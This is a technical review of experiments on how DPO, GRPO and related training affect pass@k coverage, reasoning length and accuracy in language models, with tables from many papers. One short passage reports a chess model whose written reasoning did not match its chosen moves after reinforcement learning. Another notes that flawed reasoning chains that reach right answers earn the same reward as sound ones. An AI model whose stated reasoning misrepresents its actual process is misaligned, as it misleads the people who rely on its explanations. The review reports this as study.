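All three training runs used the same loss and starting model. Adding pairs of wrong answers to the pairs of correct answers doubled the length and recovered the lost accuracy, even though the wrong-answer pairs made up only 9% of the combined set.

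Shen and colleagues tested every model at a single limit of 32,768 tokens, so they don't show how accuracy changes with the token budget either. The model trained to prefer the shortest answers might still reach its old AIME score if it were made to think longer, or it might no longer be able to use a long chain of thought. It could even be better than the original at a small budget, since the original might score below 36.7% if it had to stop after 2,580 tokens.

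Results for the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also differed greatly between the two papers. On MATH500, Shen and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with an average of 4,039 tokens, while Yang and colleagues measured 87.4% with 2,577 tokens. The 5.8-point gap presumably comes from test settings and is larger than the 3.8 points that preference training added, so comparing accuracy after training across these papers would be misleading.

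### Models that no longer reach an answer

In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, ordinary DPO taught a small model to keep thinking without finishing. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on chains of thought that they built by searching over reasoning steps from larger models. Their DPO pairs preferred a path with a correct answer to one with a wrong answer, and the two paths usually began with some of the same steps. The table gives accuracy, with the share of responses that never reached an answer in brackets:

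| Accuracy (no answer), % | After SFT | After DPO | After modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 51.4 (5.4) | 41.8 (31.8) | 51.0 (5.8) |
| AIME 2023 and 2024 | 15.0 (30.0) | 8.3 (55.0) | 8.0 (38.3) |
| Blocksworld planning | 12.4 (1.8) | 2.0 (93.6) | 12.6 (10.2) |
| Following instructions in English | 76.6 (1.7) | 6.3 (90.9) | 77.2 (1.9) |

Yin and colleagues report that DPO greatly increased output length, though they don't give the lengths. In their examples of this kind of failure, a model repeats a phrase indefinitely or keeps proposing alternatives to its last idea. Extra sequential compute, in the form of a higher token limit, is unlikely to help a model in such a loop.

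Much of the loss on MATH500 seems to have come from the model failing to stop. Among the responses that reached an answer, 54% were correct after SFT and 61% after DPO. The DPO group probably contains more easy problems, so the increase isn't evidence of better reasoning, but it does suggest the model could still solve many problems when it finished. Ending its thinking early and requiring an answer, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with s1, might have recovered some of the loss.

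When Yin and colleagues chose long correct paths as the preferred examples, 28.4% of MATH500 responses had no answer, compared with 16.2% when they chose short ones. For instructions in Chinese, the share fell from 32.3% with long paths to 1.9% with short ones. On AIME, the share was higher with short paths (60.0%) than with long ones (51.7%).

They made four changes to DPO, one after another. On English instructions, using short preferred paths cut the share of responses without an answer from 90.9% to 44.7%. Adjusting the loss to allow for some mislabelled pairs reduced it to 15.6%, and adding the ordinary SFT loss reduced it to 1.9%. The SFT loss may help because it directly rewards complete correct answers, including their endings, whereas the DPO loss can fall even as both the preferred and rejected answers become less probable.

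The last change was to ignore the steps that both paths share. This should not affect the DPO loss, because the probabilities of identical opening tokens cancel when the loss compares the two answers. MATH500 accuracy nevertheless rose from 48.6% to 51.0%. The improvement may come from an effect on the SFT loss or from noise.

Yang and colleagues also worked with small models trained on long reasoning, but long preferred answers didn't cause this damage in their experiments. Their rejected answers were short, complete solutions from another model, while Yin and colleagues used wrong paths that overlapped with the preferred answers. The starting models and training data also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the different results.

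### DPO compared with GRPO

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes with GRPO and with DPO, and tested them on 200 GSM8K questions. They measured greedy accuracy (based on one answer, generated by always taking the most probable token), majority-vote accuracy, and the consistency ratio, which is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

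At 14 billion parameters, the DPO model scored 74.0% with greedy decoding and the GRPO model 75.5%, and both reached 88.5% with voting. Voting added 14.5 points after DPO and 13.0 after GRPO, a difference of three questions. The difference in gains was larger at 1.5 billion parameters, where voting raised the DPO model from 31.5% to 44.5% and the GRPO model from 25.0% to 31.0%. The DPO model gained more even though it started with the higher score.

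These gains are only a rough measure of parallel scaling because part of them could come from replacing greedy decoding with the random sampling used for voting. Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test the original models, so we can't tell from their results whether either method increased or reduced the benefit of voting.

The accuracy comparison is not much more reliable. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, also trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on GSM8K, using the same software for all methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, the opposite order. Li measured 75.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model before any further training, while Mohammadi and colleagues reported 43.5% after DPO. The two studies used different prompts and numerical precision, and the 43.5% may be low partly because some answers were in an unexpected format.

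The ranking of methods also changed with model size in the experiments by Li:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | not tested |

SFT, DPO and SimPO finished in the reverse order at the larger size. Li trained small adapters instead of the full models at 7 billion parameters, but the two approaches differed little in a test at 3 billion. Formatting is a more likely explanation. The table's scores use a strict rule for finding the final answer. A more flexible rule lowers SimPO's score at the larger size by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, narrowing the gap from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The reversal may therefore reflect how the models present their answers more than how well they reason.

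In a separate test, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better than original DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. On the harder MATH problems, five of the main methods scored within 0.54 points of one another at this size. All these scores come from one greedy answer per problem, so a change to the loss that preserved variety in the answers could improve pass@128, as Soft Preference Learning did on hard problems, without changing them.

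### Training for the best of many answers

Developers can also use preferences to train a reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Li and colleagues developed a training method called Tail-Extrapolated Advantage from their theory, which predicts the best of N from the upper tail of the scores. The method is for developers who can draw only a small number of samples per question, $m$, during training but expect to draw many more in use.

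The method ignores all but the top share of the $m$ answers, for example the top quarter. If the lowest score in that group is $r$, the mean is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, an answer with score $u$ receives a weight proportional to

$$(u-r)+\frac{\tilde c_N}{2\sigma}\left[(u-\mu)^2-(r-\mu)^2\right]$$

The number $\tilde c_N$ grows slowly with $N$. Suppose the top four of 16 answers score 4, 2, 1 and 1, and users will draw 100 samples. Then $\tilde c_N$ is about 2.5, and the weights are about 6.1, 0, 0 and 0, so training reinforces almost only the best answer. GRPO would also reinforce the answer that scored 2, because its score is above the group average.

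Estimating a far tail from a few answers introduces error, but Li and colleagues prove that the error depends only weakly on $N$. They bound its systematic part by a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{\log N}/m$. Increasing $N$ from 8 to 1,024 samples raises this bound by a factor of about 1.8, which a developer could offset by roughly doubling $m$. A second version of the method reduces the error further. The proofs still assume that the upper tail follows a bell curve, so they don't cover rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong.

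Li and colleagues report that both versions gave better best-of-N results than GRPO on instruction-following tasks, across several language models, reward models and datasets. The methods shared the same reward model, KL penalty and number of training samples and differed only in how they weighted the answers. The result supports the argument that training for the average score gives up some of the benefit of best-of-N. But a gain over GRPO doesn't establish that GRPO made best-of-N worse than it was before training. The method also optimises the reward model's score, so it may favour answers that the reward model scores too highly.

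## Experiments on GRPO and repeated sampling

For GRPO, unlike DPO, researchers have published many pass@k curves for the same model before and after training. The best-known are in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that training with verifiable rewards makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, but that the base model solves more problems when both get enough attempts.

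### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained with GRPO and released. The mathematics models started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, or Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For programming and for mathematics problems with images, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024. The base model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples to show the base model how to format its answers.

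The trained models were ahead at small $k$, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The trained models also solved very few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After GRPO it solved 19, all among the original 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another model failed on four it had solved before training and solved one it had missed.

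The base model can also catch up much sooner. For *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight answers per question in each group:

| Pass@k (%) at k = | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, before GRPO | 64.5 | 76.2 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
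| MATH500, after GRPO | 77.5 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025, before GRPO | 7.4 | 11.4 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8 | 15.1 | 19.1 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

The curves cross between 4 and 8 attempts on MATH500 and between 8 and 16 on AIME. The AIME curves then stay within about a point of each other up to 64 attempts, and the gap at 256 is two problems. Limited headroom doesn't explain the flatter curves after GRPO. Before GRPO, going from 1 to 256 attempts recovered 89% of the MATH500 problems the model missed with one attempt, and this share fell to 69% after GRPO. On AIME, it fell from 50% to 40%.

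GRPO's lead over the base model at one attempt was smaller here than in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. GRPO raised their general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 34.5% to 74.4% at pass@1 on MATH500, and the trained model was still one point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Here, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 64.5%. Chen and colleagues also accepted a right answer in any part of the response that the model had marked as final, which raised the base model's scores on every test set. Under a stricter rule, more of GRPO's apparent gain at one attempt would have come from better formatting.

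### Right answers by luck

Lucky guesses probably inflated coverage in some of the SFT experiments, and they could also account for part of the base model's lead here. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 values. Random guessing among those values would solve about 99% of the problems within 128 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper's starting model, reached 100% after 8,192 attempts.

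They propose a measure that sets a minimum level of reliability. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $T$ problems, then

$$\text{Cover@}\tau=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{p_i\ge\tau\}$$

Cover@0.2, for example, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least a fifth of its attempts. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

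$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

Pass@$k$ weights all success-rate thresholds equally at $k=1$, but at $k=256$ more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%. Pass@256 therefore barely distinguishes a model that solves a problem often from one that solves it only once in a hundred tries.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of algebra problem with several algorithms, including PPO and KL-Cov, and tested the resulting models on integration problems. PPO is a predecessor of GRPO that trains a second network to predict rewards. KL-Cov adds a penalty on the tokens that do most to make the model's outputs less random.

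| Integration problems (%) | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

All three trained models beat the original on every measure. Among them, the GRPO model ranks first at pass@1 and at the lower threshold but third at the higher one, because it solved more problems but did so less reliably. On five other mathematics tasks, the original model's coverage fell from 14.9% at a threshold of 0.2 to 1.1% at 0.8, while the GRPO model's fell from 22.7% to 12.0%.

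A reliability threshold removes guesses, but it also removes sound solutions that the model rarely finds. Someone with a checker draws many samples to find those solutions. In the earlier worked crossover, Cover@0.2 would have been 50% both before and after training, hiding the loss of the harder half of the problems.

Checking the reasoning behind each right answer separates the two cases more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both a right answer and a correct chain of thought. They used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to check each chain several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with a modified form of GRPO.

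The base model caught up with the trained model as usual on ordinary pass@k. When solutions also had to pass the reasoning check, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH500 and another competition set, where the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the training data containing only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

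Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's reasoning chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones do so 10% of the time. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is then +0.8 for a sound chain and −0.8 for a flawed one, so the model learns to favour sound reasoning even though no one checks it. But a flawed chain that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one that does. When they repeated the DAPO training, a substantial share of the right answers on easy training problems still came from flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

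Reinforcement learning can cause a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its answer. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to name the best chess move directly and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model was their strongest player, but its reasoning did not match the moves it chose. A model fine-tuned on sequences of several moves played about as well after reinforcement learning, and its reasoning matched its moves.

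Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck and read the chains of thought themselves. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model produced at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On equally hard AIME problems, the base model produced a correct chain for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small and come from smaller models than the one Wen and colleagues tested, so they don't overturn the CoT-Pass@K result. The automatic judge may also be biased towards the fully written-out style of a trained reasoning model and mark terse but valid solutions as incomplete.

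Programming offers a cleaner test because a program will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there as in mathematics, so guessing probably doesn't explain all of the base model's advantage. But Wen and colleagues cite an exception, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported higher pass@k than its starting model up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on a programming benchmark.

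### How long the training lasts

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, and tested Qwen2.5-7B at several points during training:

| Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH (%) | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
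| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Chen and colleagues found an even larger loss relative to the gain. On two harder test sets, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

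*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, argues instead that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged some loss at pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had been too short and limited to one domain. The declines in the other two papers don't settle this, because both experiments trained repeatedly on the same mathematics problems, while ProRL concerns long training on more varied ones. One experiment went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, in 450 steps of 128 questions each, and Chen and colleagues went through theirs 20 times.

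The choice of algorithm made little difference at this scale. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with five alternatives on the same problems, and pass@256 on the test set ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%, so a short run doesn't always lower pass@256.

Larger groups should protect coverage if the argument about small groups is right. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 did improve pass@128, although the base model still did better at large $k$. The run with larger groups was cut to 220 steps for lack of compute, and shorter training may itself protect coverage. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, the opposite of its intended effect. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's improved its curve slightly but did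 not close the gap. This fits Zhou's prediction that sampling at a higher temperature can't bring back solutions that training has nearly eliminated.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others. After every epoch, Chen and colleagues retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training. Over the same period, the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that the base model had solved, and these losses kept accumulating. Some of these changes are due to chance, which Chen and colleagues analyse separately. A problem that the model solves in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of producing no right answer in 256 attempts, so it could appear newly solved on the next test without any training.

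Their explanation for the losses resembles the earlier argument about SFT, that once the model solves a problem often enough, raising its success rate adds almost nothing to pass@k. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the natural estimate of the success probability $p$ is 0.125, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on the problem then can't improve pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers more alike. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. However, the estimate from a single success can be far too high. A problem with $p=0.01$ also produces a right answer in 8% of groups, and its pass@256 can still rise by 8 points. Averaged over the plausible values of $p$, an update helps about 33 times as much on a problem with no right answers out of eight as on a problem with one.

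They tested the idea by training separate models, each of which learned only from problems with a given number of right answers out of eight at that step (0, 1, 4 or 8). The model trained on problems with no right answers ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on two benchmarks. The others tended to do worse the more right answers their problems had.

Ordinary GRPO wouldn't work in this experiment, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, without comparing it with its group, so training on an all-wrong group makes all eight answers less probable. The probability they lose passes to other answers, which may include a right one. For example, if a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and a right one 1%, halving the wrong answer's probability and raising all the others in proportion takes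 the right answer to 1.75%.

Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, applies the same principle less strictly. In its default setting, problems with 0, 1, 2 and 3 right answers out of eight get weights of about 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and problems with four or more get no update. It also gives right answers less weight than wrong ones.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Before training | GRPO | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
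|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, pass@1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH500, pass@256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The gain over the base model on AIME is three problems. On MATH500 and the two other sets, pass@256 ended within half a point of the base model's, so the method mainly prevented a loss. Its pass@1 was up to about 2.5 points lower than GRPO's. Stopping training early is simpler and achieves part of the same effect. With another method that emphasises wrong answers, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the base model's 78.5%, and lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points.

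Zhou sorted problems by the base model's success rate to see where the losses occurred. The largest loss was expected on problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has more than a 40% chance of solving in 256 attempts. Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 points, averaged over three training runs.

The proposed remedy, a per-problem anchor, has the frozen base model write eight answers to each problem. If at least one is right, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, training ignores the reward for that problem and applies only a KL penalty that holds the model close to the base model. With the anchor, pass@256 in the risky group rose by 2 points instead of falling by 39. On the Omni-MATH test set, pass@1 was 29.0% with the anchor and 25.1% without it, and pass@256 was 73.0% with it and 68.3% without it.

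These results need independent confirmation before they can be relied on heavily. They come from a single-author workshop paper, and four of its scores for the first GRPO run, at 1 and 256 attempts on two test sets, match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal. The base model's scores match as well. Yet Zhou describes 1,000 updates of 256 questions each, while Yue and colleagues got their scores after 150 steps of 128. Separate runs that different would almost never produce identical scores, so Zhou's curves can't count as a replication. The paper also reports about 201 lost problems in total but 654 in the risky group alone, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set. And preserving the base model's rare solutions can't by itself explain a pass@256 nearly 4 points above the base model's.

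The two accounts are partly compatible. Zhou reports that the losses fall on problems the base model rarely solves, and Chen and colleagues attribute them to updates on problems the model already solves. They disagree about what to do when all eight answers are wrong. Zhou would keep the model from changing, while Chen and colleagues would make those answers less likely. Neither paper tests its method against the other's.

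### Rare moves in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of each legal move in a chess position before and after GRPO. They could do this because a position has a limited number of legal moves, whereas no one can list every possible answer in mathematics with its probability. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations as a chain of thought, and then used GRPO on puzzles. The models earned a reward only if every move in the solution was right.

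On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves, and this too became more common as the puzzles got harder. Shen and colleagues tested whether the whole change amounted to lowering the temperature. This explanation fitted only moderately well, with large differences between positions, so a single temperature setting couldn't undo the change.

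A move with a probability just under 5% is rare, but repeated sampling can still find it. At 4%, it would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. If training makes such moves more common, that is compatible with the claim by Yue and colleagues that training draws on what the model could already do. The effect on whole solutions can still be large. If a puzzle needs three moves, each with a 4% chance, the model solves it in about 1 in 16,000 attempts. If training raises each move to 50%, the model solves it in 1 in 8, so a puzzle that was out of reach in practice can be solved in a few attempts.

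The gains and losses roughly cancelled in the overall scores. GRPO raised pass@1 in every run. Pass@16 improved for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for larger models and sometimes fell slightly. For these larger models, more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on GRPO.

### When the loss matters

Coverage shrank most reliably when training repeated a small set of problems many times, including problems the model already solved. It held up better in short runs and in runs that left out solved problems. Coverage most clearly grew beyond the base model's when new solutions came from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had higher coverage than the base model at every number of attempts they tested. Reinforcement learning alone produced smaller and less consistent gains, such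 as those on AIME 2025 with Bayesian Boundary Gating.

GRPO is still the better choice for someone who draws a handful of answers and has no checker. It raises the success rate of each attempt, and the rare solutions it loses would hardly ever have won a vote. Even with a perfect checker, GRPO's deficit at 16 attempts in the experiment by Chen and colleagues was only 2.5 points on MATH500 and 0.1 on AIME 2025.

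A perfect checker makes the base model surprisingly competitive with the GRPO-trained model. On MATH500, the trained model scores 77.5% with one attempt, which is between the base model's scores with two and four attempts. GRPO thus saves a few attempts per problem, which is valuable when attempts are long or checking them takes a lot of resources.

The loss matters in practice when a search runs to hundreds or thousands of automatically checked attempts, as in theorem proving and some programming tasks. At that scale, the trained model can miss several problems in every hundred that its base model would have solved, so an earlier checkpoint may be better to sample from.

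## Experiments on GRPO and the length of reasoning

GRPO can prevent a model from finding some answers that it would otherwise have found by repeated sampling. It can remove little of the benefit of longer reasoning within one answer, because a base model often stops after a few hundred tokens and so gets little of that benefit to begin with. The experiments on length mostly examine how much of this benefit GRPO creates and how many of the added tokens are wasted.

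### Length and accuracy in R1-Zero

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, that the average answer grew steadily longer over the same period. At step 8,200 they raised the limit on each answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

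The jump is better evidence that length itself helped than the steady rise is, because the higher limit is the only change they report at that step. Part of the jump may just come from answers that used to hit the limit and could now finish.

Longer answers must have helped more on some problems than on others. On the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, R1-Zero's accuracy reached 90 to 95% early in training and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%. Any tokens that later training added to answers on easy problems therefore barely improved accuracy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the finished R1 still produces excessive reasoning on simple questions.

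R1-Zero also used words such as "wait" and "verify" far more often as training went on. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether such reflection went with better answers. They drew 100 answers from R1-Zero to each of a set of MATH questions and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but the model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly, which would hide some of the benefit. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, already wrote such phrases before reinforcement learning.

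### The length bias

Some of the growth in length may come from the GRPO formula. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token gets a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$, the answer's advantage divided by its length. In a group of eight answers with two right, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so each of its tokens gets −0.0012 if the answer is 500 tokens long and −0.00012 if it is 5,000. Training therefore pushes down the probability of each token in the short wrong answer ten times as hard, and over many steps the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among right answers, the same weighting favours short ones.

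Liu and colleagues remove the bias in a variant they call Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"). It divides every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum length, and it drops the division by the standard deviation, so that the advantage is just

$$A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The second change reduces the emphasis on rare successes. Under GRPO, the only right answer in a group of eight gets 2.65 times the advantage of a right answer in an evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times under Dr. GRPO. This reduction might hurt coverage, which depends on reinforcing rare right answers.

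They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward rose, but after it levelled off they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics test sets, the two methods had similar accuracy, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The experiment changed both parts of the formula at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only* (2025) supports the explanation with different evidence. A simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than on right ones alone.

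Correcting the bias doesn't seem to change what the model learns from right or wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only right or only wrong answers, and the trends in accuracy were the same with the corrected formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, still recommends the correction when answers get longer and accuracy doesn't improve.

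Whether the bias contributed to R1-Zero's long answers is unclear. The objective that Guo and colleagues print in *Nature* scores each answer as a whole and doesn't divide by its length. The lengths that Liu and colleagues measured on 500 MATH questions don't show the expected pattern either:

| Average answer length (characters) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 |
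| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 |

If the bias from dividing by length had caused the growth in answer length, wrong answers should have lengthened more than right ones. This comparison is rough, because R1-Zero can correctly answer harder questions than its base model can, and harder questions need longer answers. The bias is a more serious concern for smaller replications of R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

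### Accuracy within a fixed limit

Reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy without a higher token limit. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO and compared the result, Oat-Zero-7B, with other models at one or two limits:

| Average accuracy on five mathematics sets (%) | 3,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with its best prompt | 38.2 | not tested |
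| Oat-Zero-7B | 51.4 | not tested |
| OpenReasoner-Zero-7B | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.5 | 54.7 |

Oat-Zero-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO, scores 13 points above its base model at a limit of 3,000 tokens. It has no score at 8,000 because the base model can handle only about 4,000 tokens of text. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned long chains by SFT on R1's outputs, gains 26 points when the limit rises from 3,000 to 8,000. OpenReasoner-Zero-7B, trained with PPO from a base model, gains only 3. The lower limit probably cut off many of the distilled model's answers. At 3,000 tokens it scores 23 points below Oat-Zero-7B, but its score at 8,000 is 3 points above Oat-Zero-7B's score at 3,000.

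### Longer answers to questions already solved

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, measured waste directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a group-relative method and drew 32 answers to each test question at many points in training. At five of these points, from the start to step 100, they picked out the questions that the model already solved at least 87.5% of the time. They then followed each fixed set through the rest of training. Their measure, the length-scaling tax, is

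$$\text{tax}=\frac{L-L^{\star}}{L^{\star}}$$

where $L$ is the model's average length on the set and $L^{\star}$ is the shortest average at any checkpoint that was accurate enough on it. Fixing the questions avoids the confounding between length and difficulty described earlier.

| Training questions and token limit | Step | Tax on solved questions (%) | Gain in overall pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
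| All, 4,096 | 240 | 14–21 | 9.1 |
| All, 8,192 | 240 | 26–41 | 9.7 |
| All, 4,096 | 400 | 40–45 | 11.8 |
| All, raised from 4,096 to 8,192 at step 300 | 400 | 34–42 | 12.6 |
| Hard only, 4,096 | 400 | 50–58 | 11.8 |

By step 400, answers to solved questions were 40 to 45% longer than they needed to be, while accuracy was largely stable. The answers also contained more repeated phrases and more words of hesitation and checking. Using the shortest checkpoint as the reference slightly overstates the excess length, since some checkpoint will be short by chance, but chance wouldn't make the excess rise steadily. Training only on hard questions increased the excess length and didn't change the overall gain in accuracy.

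The explanation resembles Zhou's account of lost coverage. When every answer in a group is right, GRPO gets no signal to keep those answers short, while updates from harder questions make the model reason longer on easy ones too. Correcting the division by length wouldn't prevent this, because the advantages in such groups are all zero.

Wan and colleagues propose a remedy that, on solved questions only, trains the model towards a running average of its own recent weights, which still gives shorter answers. Harder questions keep the ordinary reward. On mathematics, the average tax fell from 19.0% to −3.7%, slightly below the reference length, while average pass@1 stayed the same or improved. At least some of the added length was therefore avoidable. This result covers only easy questions, and longer answers may be worth the extra compute on hard ones.

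### Ord's decomposition

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the longer chains of thought that it makes possible. He used benchmark data from the research organisation Epoch AI to compare two Anthropic models. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model with scores at several token counts. The other was the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be the model that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from.

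Write $a_0$ for the earlier model's accuracy and $n_0$ for the number of tokens it uses. Let $f(n)$ be a line through the reasoning model's scores, plotted against the logarithm of the token count, and $n_1$ its largest count. The total improvement then splits into two parts:

$$f(n_1)-a_0=\underbrace{f(n_0)-a_0}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{f(n_1)-f(n_0)}_{\text{length}}$$

The training effect is how much better the reasoning model would do than the earlier model if it used no more tokens. Any further improvement counts as an effect of length.

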